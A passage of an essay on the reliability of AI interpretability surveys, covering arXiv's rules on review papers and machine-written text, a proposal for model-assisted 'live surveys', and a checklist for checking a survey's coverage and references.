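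On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would consider computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained why in the announcement, which 404 Media quoted: "We now receive hundreds of review articles every month". It gave no figures for how many of these were written by language models.

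Elazar and Antoniak (2026) reported in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that in 2025 a commercial detector flagged the abstracts of 43.3% of computer science reviews and 23.3% of other papers. They estimated that there were 4,783 machine-written reviews and 26,801 other machine-written papers, because other papers are far more numerous. The rule therefore doesn't address most machine-written papers. These estimates probably overstate how many papers a machine wrote from start to finish. When the researchers ran the detector on the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them, and it could not distinguish machine writing from heavy machine editing.

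The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 2.4% of the papers on computer vision, 49.2% of those on computers and society, and 59.7% of those that a database had tagged as safety research.

These figures show that stopping review papers would not stop machine-written papers. They are weaker evidence against stricter checks on review papers, because a bad survey can mislead many newcomers at once. But peer review often takes months, so surveys will either be older when they reach arXiv or appear on websites that databases don't cover.

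arXiv has since threatened authors of any kind of paper with a one-year ban if there is clear proof that they did not check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, gave invented references as an example, according to 404 Media. Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, notes that Dietterich made this announcement on X and not on arXiv's own site. After the ban, authors may submit only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

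### Surveys that keep changing

Lin and colleagues would replace one-off surveys with "Dynamic Live Surveys". Someone sets up a wiki with a defined scope and a list of key works. A language model adds summaries of new preprints, conference papers and benchmark results within hours. Experts then correct the summaries, reorganise the topics and compare the methods. The site records who changed what, and contributors can develop a rival way of organising the field in a separate copy and merge it after a vote. Every three or six months, the site saves a fixed version that people can cite.

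This would have helped with the gap in *Unboxing the Black Box*, but it has other problems. The model wouldn't watch forums or company websites, where much of this field's evidence appears. Its summaries would arrive within hours, before anyone had tried to replicate the results. The model can also invent details, one of Lin and colleagues' main complaints about machine-written surveys, so the plan depends on experts who keep checking. Lin and colleagues offer them badges and co-authorship, but experts may still prefer to spend the time on their own research.

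Voting on what a live survey says is also a problem when researchers disagree. If most contributors worked on sparse autoencoders, they could vote to put a neuron-based account in a footnote. The survey would need to show the rival accounts side by side, along with the evidence that distinguishes them.

### How to check a survey

A reader can find many of these problems in under an hour.

- Look for the date of the last search and the newest works in the main tables. The publication date can be a year or two later.
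- Pick an important paper that uses unusual terms, such as *Zoom In*, and see whether the survey's search terms would have found it.
- Search the reference list for company websites and forum posts. A survey of sparse autoencoders that omits Google DeepMind's negative results is incomplete.
- See whether the survey draws on both communities. A section on activation patching should mention work from 2020, and a section on probes should mention control tasks.
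- For each method the survey recommends, look for a test that the method failed. If there is none, the authors probably collected only successes.
- Check whether a claim that a method is "widely accepted" rests on citations, on use or on tests of faithfulness.
- Compare the authors and references of two surveys before treating them as separate evidence.
- Open three references at random and read enough to see whether they exist and support the sentence that cites them.
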